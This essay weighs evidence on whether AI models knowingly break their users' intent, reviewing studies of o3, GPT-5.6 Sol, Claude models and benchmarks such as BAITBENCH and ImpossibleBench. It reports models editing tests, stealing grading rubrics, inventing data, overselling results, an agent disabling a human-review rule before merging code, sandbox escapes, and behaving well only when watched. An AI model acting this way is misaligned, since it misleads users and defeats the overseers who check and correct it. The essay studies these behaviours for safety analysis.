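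Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain why better knowledge might not help. They consider an agent that plans with two learned models. One predicts the next state of the world from the current state and the agent's action, and the other predicts the reward for each state. If the reward model is systematically biased, improving the state model can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong goal. The knowledge that a shopkeeper will object to theft could be entirely in the state model, as a prediction about what happens next.

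### What this does to the two arguments

The selective robot gets the best score and also understands the most, because it has to know which behaviour people will punish and when they are likely to see it. It does harm without being confused, so the incoherence argument doesn't apply to it.

The reply is much weaker against the testing argument. A robot that always steals will fail its first watched errand, as will the over-literal robot that Narayanan and Kapoor imagined. A robot that cannot tell when people are watching will pay on every errand if the detection rate is high enough. Only a robot that steals only when unwatched will pass its tests and then steal. The reply therefore threatens the testing argument only if a system behaves differently under test, so it must recognise tests or respond to something that tends to accompany them.

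Ngo and colleagues describe "situationally-aware reward hacking", in which a system behaves as intended most of the time and exploits flaws in its reward only where it predicts that nobody will notice. They distinguish it from deceptive alignment because it can happen entirely within training and needs no plan to wait for power. As a precedent, they cite a 2001 experiment in which digital organisms evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them. The organisms stopped their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards, so behaving well only under observation evidently does not require much intelligence.

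Correction can also mislead supervisors. When they penalise the misbehaviour they catch, the system learns which kinds go unnoticed. Ngo and colleagues warn that supervisors will then struggle to tell whether a later version behaves better or just misbehaves more subtly.

However, an owner can learn about theft without watching the errand, since the shop might count its stock every evening. If this exposes one unwatched theft in a hundred, the robot will keep stealing, because 1 percent is well below its threshold. After 300 thefts, there is about a 95 percent chance that the owner knows. This robot is careless about its future because each trip is scored separately. A robot that maximised its total score over several years would lose far more if its owner shut it down, so it would have a reason to be more careful. The testing argument is therefore weakest for systems that are good at recognising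 tests and also care about the long run.

### Whether language models learn to care as well as to understand

The delivery robot cares only about its score because the example defines it that way. Sceptics can reasonably answer that nobody builds language models like this. Developers first train them to predict human writing, then usually train them further by rewarding the kinds of answers that people rate highly. A model trained this way might acquire human motives along with human concepts.

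Barnett defends part of this in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. In 2017 Nate Soares of MIRI used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room because its program mentions only filling a cauldron, and called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he saw was that the program left out many other things Mickey cared about. Barnett argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had largely overcome this difficulty, because it could judge whether an outcome was good or bad about as sensibly as an average person and generally did what people intended.

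Barnett agrees that MIRI never thought a superintelligent AI would fail to understand human values, and that getting an AI to care about them is a separate problem. But he objects that MIRI used to present specifying human values as difficult too, and should become more optimistic now that this part looks easier. That seems fair. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted AI would be this good at language so early.

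The delivery company could apply Barnett's idea by replacing its speed score with the verdict of a language model that judges each trip as a decent person would. This would correct the original mistake, because theft would now score badly on every trip the judge could fully see. But if a trip's record leaves out the theft, the judge sees only a quick delivery. Ngo and colleagues describe a real case in which human judges knew what they wanted but could not see whether they were getting it. The judges rewarded an agent for grabbing a ball with a claw, and it learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it looked as though it was grasping the ball.

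*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* also addresses motivation directly. Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might understand human morality without caring about it, but finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its good behaviour generalises, as we would expect of a person. He adds that this does not immediately imply that AI smarter than humans will be easy to align. Good behaviour across many ordinary conversations is some evidence of motive, but it is weaker evidence about situations where a system could gain from behaving badly and nobody would find out, because those are the cases in which the two explanations differ.

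Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. His argument starts from the frame problem, which is that it is impossible to examine every sequence of events that might matter. With about 30 possible moves a turn and 60 turns, a chess player would have to consider 30⁶⁰ games, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No physical system can search through so many possibilities, so any real intelligence must ignore nearly all of them. Heylighen says that values pick out the relevant ones.

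According to Heylighen, language models get these values from human text. They choose each next word by its plausibility, and people mostly write what their readers find morally acceptable. If someone asks a model to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, it will propose plausible steps, such as better machinery. He puts the probability that it suggests human flesh as a raw material at zero.

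This is a good explanation of why chatbots do not behave like Yudkowsky's wish-granting device. The frame problem shows that a mind needs some way to filter out what is irrelevant, but a mind can have such a filter without being kind. An experienced burglar also notices only what matters to him, such as the unlocked window and the sleeping dog. Human text, including novels and court reports, describes many burglars, so the plausible next step depends on the situation. Heylighen also accepts that forcing a language model to maximize one measure would encourage reward hacking, and he considers this a bad idea that would make the model less flexible and less intelligent. Developers may still do a milder version of this by training a model that has already absorbed human values to score highly on particular tasks.

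Even a little real motivation could change the robot's behavior a lot. Suppose its early training left it with an aversion to theft worth *w* points, which applies whether or not anybody is watching. An unwatched theft would then be worth −8 − *w* to the robot, so it would pay whenever *w* is above 12. No penalty could have had this effect on unwatched trips. But the aversion has to outweigh the time that stealing saves, so if stealing saved 200 minutes, *w* would have to be above 200.

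Further training on speed could also weaken the robot's aversion to stealing, because undetected thefts would earn high scores. But the robot would have to steal at least occasionally first, since reinforcement learning can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. This favours the sceptics, because a model that starts with good habits might never try the bad behaviour that training would reward.

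Yudkowsky and Soares do not think partly good values would be enough. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, they argue that caring about people in the right way is "a narrow target". People would flourish in a world reshaped by an AI only if the outcome it most preferred, among those it could reach, included flourishing people. An AI with roughly humanlike values might prefer something else. This argument is about an AI with enormous power, whereas a moderate dislike of stealing would solve most of the problem for a robot that can steal from one shop.

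### Salib and Goldstein: human-like and still risky

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, accept much of the sceptics' case in their May 2025 essay for AI Frontiers. They distinguish two versions of orthogonality. The minimal version holds that capable systems are not automatically good, which is a reason for caution. The stronger version, which the classic arguments rely on, treats an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which would leave room for humanity. Salib and Goldstein think imitation undermines the stronger version, because a system that learns by copying people will probably end up with roughly human-like goals.

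Salib and Goldstein test this against a variant of the paperclip story in which an AI must make exactly one million paperclips. The AI is never quite certain of its count, so it converts the solar system into equipment for checking. They find it hard to imagine a modern chatbot doing this, since language models do not seem to maximize anything. They also cite the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thought that calling catastrophe the default was a vast overstatement. Salib had argued separately that an AI might not want to build a more powerful successor, because it could not be sure the successor would share its goals.

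Salib and Goldstein still think AI could be catastrophic, for two different reasons. One is that human-like systems may compete with people over scarce resources, as people compete with each other, sometimes by going to war. Whether an AI cooperates might depend on what it expects people to do, so Salib and Goldstein propose giving sufficiently capable AI systems basic legal rights to make contracts, hold property and bring certain lawsuits. Better understanding would not remove this danger, since rivals often understand each other well. But this is a separate argument for concern, and it does not require a misspecified goal.

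Their other reason, which bears directly on the sceptics' rejoinder, concerns how reasoning models are trained. These models start as ordinary language models, then go through a second phase of training that rewards long chains of reasoning when they reach correct answers in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Salib and Goldstein compare this phase to the training of AlphaZero, which learned from winning and losing rather than from copying people. They suggest that if imitation made the first language models human-like, the second phase may make later ones "swerve back in the other direction". This fits awkwardly with their remark earlier in the essay that gains in reasoning had come mostly from imitating humans. The second phase has since become a normal part of training leading models, so their worry about it is more relevant than the earlier reassurance.

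There is now some evidence that models can understand what their developers want and still act against it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses "reward-seeking" for a model's choice to please its grader even when it knows that this conflicts with its developers' wishes. The researchers found such behaviour in leading models, and it trended upward over one company's reinforcement learning run.

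## Whether reasoning models know they are breaking the user's intent

A model that exploits a flawed score may have misunderstood the task, or it may have understood the task and pursued the score anyway. Sceptics can call a misunderstanding an ordinary defect and expect it to fade as models improve. But a model that understood the task would be a counterexample to the incoherence argument, and improvement might not stop the exploit. Here, a model "knows" it is breaking the user's intent if it can tell what the user wanted and had that information available when it acted, whether or not it is conscious.

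The most cited evidence is *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR thinks the models it caught cheating "seem misaligned with the user's goals", and denies that they were "incapable of understanding what the users want".

### Reward hacking by o3

METR gives models programming and AI research tasks that a program scores. It first tested the tasks on people and AI agents to make sure the instructions were clear and cheating was difficult. Several recent models still cheated, by changing the code that scored them or by finding and submitting an answer that the scoring system had stored. Most of the published examples come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

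How often this happened depended on the task. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of its runs on the HCAST task suite. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, or roughly 30 percent of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that the higher rate on RE-Bench was partly because o3 could read the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the attempts. The research tasks may also have been harder.

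These figures are probably too low. For HCAST, METR had another model flag suspicious runs and then reviewed those by hand. For RE-Bench, it started with runs that had implausibly high scores. When METR compared the two methods on runs by an older model, each missed cases the other caught.

METR then asked o3 whether a plan it had produced to exploit the scorer adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" 10 times out of 10. The CoastRunners boat had no concept of a race, so it could not have answered such a question.

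All 10 answers were about the same plan, though. They show that o3 judged that plan consistently, but they are little evidence of how many of its other exploits it would have called contrary to the user's intent. On some tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits were what the user intended. METR says that o3 seemed aware of cheating on "many other tasks", but gives no overall count.

Some cases were hard to classify. In one programming task, o3 often assumed that the answers were available somewhere and wrote code to read them, though none existed. METR counted this as reward hacking but was unsure whether it was cheating. In another task, models used operations that the instructions had forbidden. METR left that task out because the models might have done this to raise their scores or might just have forgotten the rule.

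People who attempted the same tasks earned money for high scores, and METR knew of only one who had cheated the way the models did. People also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. The comparison still suggests that the instructions were reasonably clear, since nearly everyone who read them understood that they should not tamper with the scoring code.

### Telling the model not to cheat

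If o3 was confused about the rules, clearer rules should have reduced its hacking. METR tested this on a task that asks for a faster version of a program for training a language model, while keeping the trained model almost the same. It ran the original prompt and four versions with added text 20 times each, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to hack. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results. The last column below gives the range of underlying rates that fit each result reasonably well (a 95 percent Wilson interval).

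| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76–99% |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |

Twenty runs are too few to rank the wordings. Even if telling o3 not to reward hack made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap of at least two runs from the original prompt more than half the time. Reward hacking rose to 95 percent when the prompt asked for intended methods, but a gap that large would also appear by chance about a third of the time.

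The samples are big enough to show that none of the instructions worked well. If an instruction had cut the true hacking rate to 30 percent, the chance of seeing 14 or more hacks in 20 runs would be about 1 in 4,000. Across the three short instructions, there were 49 hacks in 60 runs, or 82 percent, almost exactly the rate with no instruction.

However, these results cover one model on one task, and o3 was unusually prone to hacking on that task. OpenAI's systems also blocked some of the prompts as usage policy violations, and METR reran them, which could have removed some hacking runs from the count. METR thought o3 would probably find the appeal to medical research contrived, so we can't infer from the result what o3 would do if it believed that patients depended on its work.

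*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week project by a software engineer, ran o3 on the same task 10 times, and an AI judge classified all 10 runs as hacking. The engineer added a sentence that ruled out the specific shortcut o3 was taking, then had the whole prompt rewritten for clarity, but neither change helped. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the hacking to 3 of 10 runs.

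This counts against the view that o3 had misunderstood. The warning only attached a penalty to cheating, much like the penalty for theft in the delivery robot's score. It did not explain what counted as cheating, yet o3 apparently knew well enough what to avoid. A more innocent reading is that o3 took the warning as a sign that somebody would enforce the rules, so it should take them seriously. The engineer also tried several wordings in turn, with 10 runs for each and one automated judge, so I would not put much weight on the exact numbers.

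The replication also found signs that o3 thought it was in a contest. Its visible messages mentioned an "autograder environment" and a scoreboard. METR had raised the possibility that models might treat its tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. A model that did so would not be knowingly defying the user's wishes. When the engineer rewrote the request as a chatty message from a colleague about to go to lunch, o3 went back to hacking, though the engineer admitted that the message was obviously made up. Even if o3 did take these tasks for games, a user with a real task would have to rely on o3 not to mistake that task for a game.

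### The chess study and its critics

In February 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, published a study in which language models played Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. Morris (2025) reported it in *Sore loser*, an article for Fortune, as a case of AI cheating to win. The models could access the files that ran the game, and some changed the recorded position or otherwise interfered with their opponent. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a later set of tests posted on the forum LessWrong, gives Palisade's rates for this behaviour as 88 percent for o3, 36 percent for the earlier reasoning model o1-preview, and zero for Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7.

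While losing one chess game, o1-preview wrote down why it was changing its approach. Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* quotes it as noting that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish* reports that the researchers thought describing the opponent as "powerful" in the prompt was enough to make the model manipulate the game files. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 tried similar tricks only after the researchers suggested them.

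Critics of the study blame the prompt. The models were told to look around and to win, against an opponent they could not beat by playing chess. They were not told that they were in a tournament or that anyone wanted to measure their skill. Editing a chess position is often innocent. A programmer would do it to see how Stockfish handles a lost game, and someone locked in a room whose door opened only when Stockfish lost would hardly be cheating by editing the file. On this view, o1-preview solved a puzzle, and the headlines made it sound dishonest.

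Defenders of the study answer that everyone, including the models, knows the rules of chess, and that most models kept playing under the same prompt. The second point is weaker than it looks, because the models may have differed in how they read the prompt rather than in how much they cared about the user's wishes.

The remark by o1-preview also helps the critics. It shows that the model could tell a fair win from an unfair one, but that it read the instruction as narrowly as possible, rather like the robot Narayanan and Kapoor imagined. If o1-preview really concluded that the user would accept an unfair win, it misjudged what the user wanted rather than knowingly going against it.

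The LessWrong tests varied the prompt to separate these explanations. With the original wording, o3 hacked in 72 percent of games. With "Please don't cheat" in the prompt, it hacked in 12 percent and planned or hinted at a hack without attempting one in another 24 percent. The rate for o1-preview fell from 16 percent to zero. So the critics seem to have been largely right about o1-preview. They were also right about much of o3's behaviour, but the games in which it hacked despite the instruction are harder to excuse.

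*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* also included a shortened version of the programming task that o3 had always hacked. In this version, o3 planned a hack in 98 percent of runs, and a plain request not to cheat made little difference. A request that mentioned copying an existing solution reduced the hacking, although a similar request had failed in the engineer's replication. Because the results are so sensitive to wording, it is risky to draw conclusions from any single prompt.

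In the chess games, telling the models to win "at all costs" raised o1-preview's rate from 16 to 41 percent, but o3's only from 72 to 76 percent. o3 may already have been treating the original prompt as if it included those words. The LessWrong post speculates that large amounts of training on automatically scored tasks could teach a model to treat every prompt this way, because doing so earns more reward on average. Such a model could describe its users' wishes correctly when asked, so it would not exactly be misunderstanding them, but it would have learned to act on something else.

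### What models write before they act

A model's answer to a question about its conduct is imperfect evidence of what it knew at the time, because the question might be what made it notice that it had done something wrong. The text it wrote before being asked is better evidence, and reasoning models produce a lot of such text.

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which showed models in training writing in their chain of thought that they would cheat. Rogero reprints several excerpts, including one that ends with "Let's hack" after describing a way around the tests.

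METR found the same in o3 with OpenAI's help. OpenAI ran an automated classifier over the private reasoning from 2,752 of METR's past queries, then shared the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random others. The flagged reasoning described reward hacking and closely matched o3's visible output. So in these cases, o3 had considered the exploit before using it.

*Tmax* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to work from a command line, has a particularly clear example from a small model. The task was to break a cipher, and the model took the key from a place where it was not supposed to look. It wrote that its solution "cheats" and that it needed to fix this, then submitted the solution anyway and scored zero. This is one of only two clear cases from a light check, but the model acknowledged the cheating without being asked.

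*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives a better idea of what models usually write. It tests 13 models on multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data or searching logs, that can be done honestly or by taking a shortcut. The prompts do not mention cheating or monitoring. The rate at which models took shortcuts ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Among models that reveal their reasoning, 72 percent of the episodes with a shortcut included an explicit rationale for it.

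Thaman does not claim that this figure is the share of hacks in which the model knew it was doing wrong. The models typically present the exploit as sensible. One reasoned that using a folder of precomputed results would be "much more efficient" than searching the raw logs. Another decided to make up plausible measurements because it was short of time and should prioritise "producing a valid submission". The first model might have thought it was allowed to look in the folder, but it is much harder to believe that a model capable of building a data pipeline thought its user wanted invented measurements.

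The other 28 percent of episodes had no stated rationale, but the models may still have known they were breaking the user's intent. Models sometimes leave out of their reasoning things that influenced their answers, so even a rationale they do give may not be what drove the behaviour. Later work described in METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), however, found that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always revealed enough for an automated monitor to notice. A complicated exploit is therefore likely to leave a written trace, though a simple one may not.

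### Models that call their own method invalid

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting how often models admit that something is wrong. The researchers asked seven AI agents to build models that predict a number or label from a table of data, and to score as high as possible on a public test. They had planted a shortcut in the data that raised the public score but failed on a hidden test. In one task, for example, the same sources appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a source's typical value without learning to predict anything. Two AI judges classified an average of 57.1 percent of runs as reward hacking.

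Both judges agreed on 681 hacking runs, and another model then read what the agents had written in them. It found at least some awareness of the problem in 92.4 percent. That headline figure covers very different remarks:

- In 42.7 percent of the runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a success.
- In 33.0 percent, it expressed only a general concern about whether the result would hold up on new data.
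- In 16.6 percent, it questioned whether the method was valid.

Only the 16.6 percent looks much like an admission. An agent that presented the shortcut as a success may have been sincere, because the basic instructions were simply to get the best score and did not forbid this kind of lookup.

In half the runs, however, the researchers added a rule forbidding it. The rule named these kinds of shortcut and told agents to discard any result that seemed to depend on one and report the issue. The hacking rate fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. GPT-5.4 improved by 24.4 points, while most other agents changed little.

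The rule had a bigger effect on what the agents wrote. Prasad and colleagues compared 238 matched pairs of runs in which an agent hacked both with and without the rule. With the rule, the share that presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5 to 36.6 percent, and the share that questioned its validity rose from 9.7 to 26.5 percent. In this last group, about 63 runs, the agent had been told to discard such a method, wrote that its own method was doubtful, and submitted it anyway. Some of these agents may have thought that reporting the problem was enough, but under the rule they had to discard the method as well.

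These runs matter more to the incoherence argument than the 92.4 percent does, because a modest number of clear exceptions is enough to refute the argument as a general rule. How worried anyone should be depends instead on how common such cases are and what is at stake in them. The stakes here were very low, since the task was to predict numbers in a made-up table.

### The effect of reasoning training

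*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four openly available models with versions of them that developers had trained to reason using reinforcement learning. In every pair, the version trained to reason exploited its tasks more often, by between 32 and 170 percent. These are relative increases, so a model that had exploited 20 percent of its tasks would go to about 26 percent at the low end and 54 percent at the high end. If models exploited tasks mainly because they were confused, training that makes them better at reasoning should have lowered these rates.

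The tasks covered eight settings, five of them outside programming. In one, a customer service bot could avoid bad ratings by not sending angry customers the link to the rating page. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota by recording sales that did not count. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, perhaps because developers do much of this training on code.

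Thaman found a bigger gap between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, exploited 0.6 percent of tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training used reinforcement learning, exploited 13.9 percent. Because the models differ in their whole later training, the comparison cannot isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

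Some of the increase arose because, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note, the models without reasoning training sometimes made too little progress in the harder settings to have a chance to cheat. They also found that the trained models mentioned loopholes more often, but could not tell whether these models thought about loopholes more or were just more likely to write such thoughts down. More reasoning training could therefore make a model state its awareness more often without changing what it knows.

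Ambiguity also explains part of the behaviour. In a data-entry setting, one task file was empty, and the scoring program checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the scoring program and invented a summary of a nonexistent article. When the researchers told models that they could skip a task they could not do, the rate of invented answers fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, which still invented them 7 percent of the time. Many of the models may have assumed they had to submit something. Permission to give up worked less well in the coding settings, where one of the tests could be passed only with a wrong answer.

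Models also seem to exploit shortcuts more often when tasks are harder. Thaman made harder versions of the benchmark's tasks, with more data and tighter limits, but left the shortcuts unchanged. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from zero to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3, though the smallest increases could be chance. Harder tasks may confuse models more, but the simpler explanation is that shortcuts become more attractive as the honest work gets longer, as they tend to for people who know what their employer wants.

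### Controlling what the model believes

All these studies have to infer what a model knows from what it writes or does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a 2026 collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, partly avoids this difficulty by controlling the model's beliefs. As Rogero describes it, the researchers gave o3 extra training that taught it what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader.

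Here the researchers had told the model what people wanted, so an ambiguous prompt is a much less likely explanation. A belief instilled by extra training may not work quite like one the model forms by reading an ordinary request, and a sceptic could reasonably ask for the same result without that training. But it would be strange to say that o3 chose the grader because it misunderstood what its developers meant.

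## Whether testing and correction remove the behaviour before it matters

A model that knowingly breaks its user's intent is a counterexample to the incoherence argument, but the testing argument still holds if owners catch such models and correct them in time. That depends on what companies and customers do, and by December 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence about this.

### Models that failed and went on sale anyway

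OpenAI had been selling o3 for two months when METR published its findings on the model in June 2025. Some later models did no better. Rogero quotes METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode. It tried elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. The figure comes from one unfinished set of tasks, which probably had more loopholes than a finished one, so it is a poor guide to how often the model cheats in general.

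In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly the length of software task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so much that the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure, as METR normally does, gave about 11 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of these estimates as robust.

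Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had run on the same agent software, though METR notes that prompts and task wording also affect the rate. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal tests it was not supposed to see.

On the day METR published, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 13 days later, accompanied the launch "at scale, around the world". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* had publicised the problem before the general release, so customers could have known about it.

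The testing argument is partly right here. OpenAI released the model in stages, and outside testers found the flaw before the public launch. But METR had tested the final version, and OpenAI released it anyway.

A defender could reply that the release was sensible. METR thought capability was still the more important limit on catastrophic risk, and it did not believe Sol could fully automate AI research. On this account, the testers concluded that the flaw didn't matter yet. That may well be correct, but their conclusion relied on Sol's limited capability, whereas the testing argument is that a system that behaves badly will not advance.

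METR's independence was also limited because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. However, METR says OpenAI's review did not change any of the conclusions.

### How common the behaviour is

Most measurements of cheating need somebody to judge whether a shortcut was legitimate. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this by making honest success impossible. They took tasks from two coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. A test might require a prime-checking function to reject 7. The instructions gave the specification priority, so any model that passed the tests must have violated it.

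GPT-5 passed 76 percent of one set of these tasks, which involved realistic software projects with many files, but only 2.9 percent of a simpler set of single-file problems. Some models edited the tests, although the prompt had forbidden it. Others found ways around the ban, such as returning an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with.

Users can reduce this cheating with stricter prompts. On a set of single-file problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with a loose prompt and 1 percent with a strict one, with instructions to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The same change cut o3's rate from over 85 percent to 33 percent. METR's short instructions to o3 had much less effect, perhaps because "do not cheat" doesn't cover what a model should do when it is stuck.

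The strict prompt was less useful on the larger projects, where GPT-5 still cheated on 54 percent of tasks with contradictory tests, compared with 66 percent under a looser prompt. Letting the model hand the task to a human worked better, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes a different kind of shortcut, found at Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool. The evidence comes from an audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that uses real bugs from public software. Programmers have already fixed these bugs, and the fixes are often online. An AI auditor read each run without seeing whether it had passed, and concluded that in 63 percent of the successful runs the model had retrieved the known fix instead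 of working one out. The model usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in the project's stored history.

Jain then removed the history and restricted internet access. The model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7 to 54.0.

Calling this misalignment is a stretch, though. A programmer who found that somebody had already fixed a bug would normally use the fix, and Jain mentions no rule against it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, so looking up the answer may sometimes have been the only way to pass. Cursor's audit shows that scores can badly overstate what a model can do by itself, but it is weaker evidence that the model was acting against anyone's wishes.

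*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating more strictly, as going outside a task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. The tasks were hacking exercises with set limits, and an automated monitor read the transcripts. Every model sometimes tried to cheat. The monitor may have missed cases, so AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

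More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI infers that the details of training matter a great deal. That should encourage Narayanan and Kapoor, because developers control training. But AISI notes that people had reported such behaviour in leading models more than a year earlier, so training it away robustly "may not be easy".

All of these results come from tests. The best figures for ordinary use are from the research group Transluce, which looked for misbehaviour in about 8,600 real coding sessions. As Rogero explains, it measured overselling, where an agent misleads the user about how well the work went, and monitor evasion, where it weakens a check on its work. Severe cases of each, meaning those that were flagrant or had serious consequences, occurred in nearly 2 percent of the sessions from a public collection. In one severe case, an agent switched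 off the rule that required a human to review its code, merged the code, and switched the rule back on.

The two percent figure is an average over very uneven data. One user's sessions, which had unusually explicit review rules, accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion. An AI judge made the classifications, though the researchers checked samples by hand.

Even so, these rates are high by the standards of the testing argument. If severe overselling occurs independently in 1.8 percent of sessions, the chance of 200 sessions without it is 0.982²⁰⁰, or under 3 percent. A company that uses coding agents every day would pass 200 sessions quickly. If the testing argument is right, such companies should notice the overselling and stop using the agent. Some presumably did notice, yet developers kept delegating more work to coding agents.

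### What developers have corrected

Developers are working on the problem, and some improvements are large. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7, though OpenAI's models improved less clearly. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own tests, reports lower rates of cheating for Claude Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.6 on coding problems that have no honest solution, and on similar tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen.

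The biggest reported drop is in how often models reach outside a sandbox, the closed-off environment in which developers run models they do not fully trust. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1 percent.

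| What the researchers measured | Earlier Claude model | Later Claude model |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking on impossible coding problems | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Hacking on impossible screen-based tasks | Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
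| Use of outside credentials or files in a weakened sandbox | Mythos 5: 39% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
| Points lost on SWE-bench Pro without access to known fixes | Opus 4.6: under 1 | Opus 4.8 Max: 14.1 |

The last row shows the opposite trend. Jain found almost no gap for Opus 4.6 and a large one for Opus 4.8 Max, so Anthropic's models were becoming more inclined to look up answers even as other kinds of hacking declined. OpenAI's models generally had smaller gaps, which did not escalate in the same way. In the sandbox row, 39 percent is itself a bad result for a model that came out after Mythos Preview. Correction has worked, but unevenly, and a problem can return in a new model.

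This also differs from the shutdown and redesign in Narayanan and Kapoor's robot example. AI companies mostly leave the faulty model on sale and try to improve the next one, so customers use each version with whatever faults it has.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, seem to offer the sceptics something better, a benchmark on which more capable models reward hack less. The researchers asked coding agents to build 30 substantial programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Agents could see tests of each feature on its own. Hidden tests then used the features in combination, which the written specification also required. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the difference

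Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed).

All the models did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though never zero.

However, most of this gap has little to do with cheating. In a typical case, an agent built a database whose commands each worked alone but failed in combination, so it passed 100 percent of the visible tests and 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say that this agent was not deliberately reward hacking. Deliberate exploits were rare. The trend mainly shows that more capable models write better programs, which supports the idea that honest mistakes fade as models improve but does not show that deliberate exploitation fades too.

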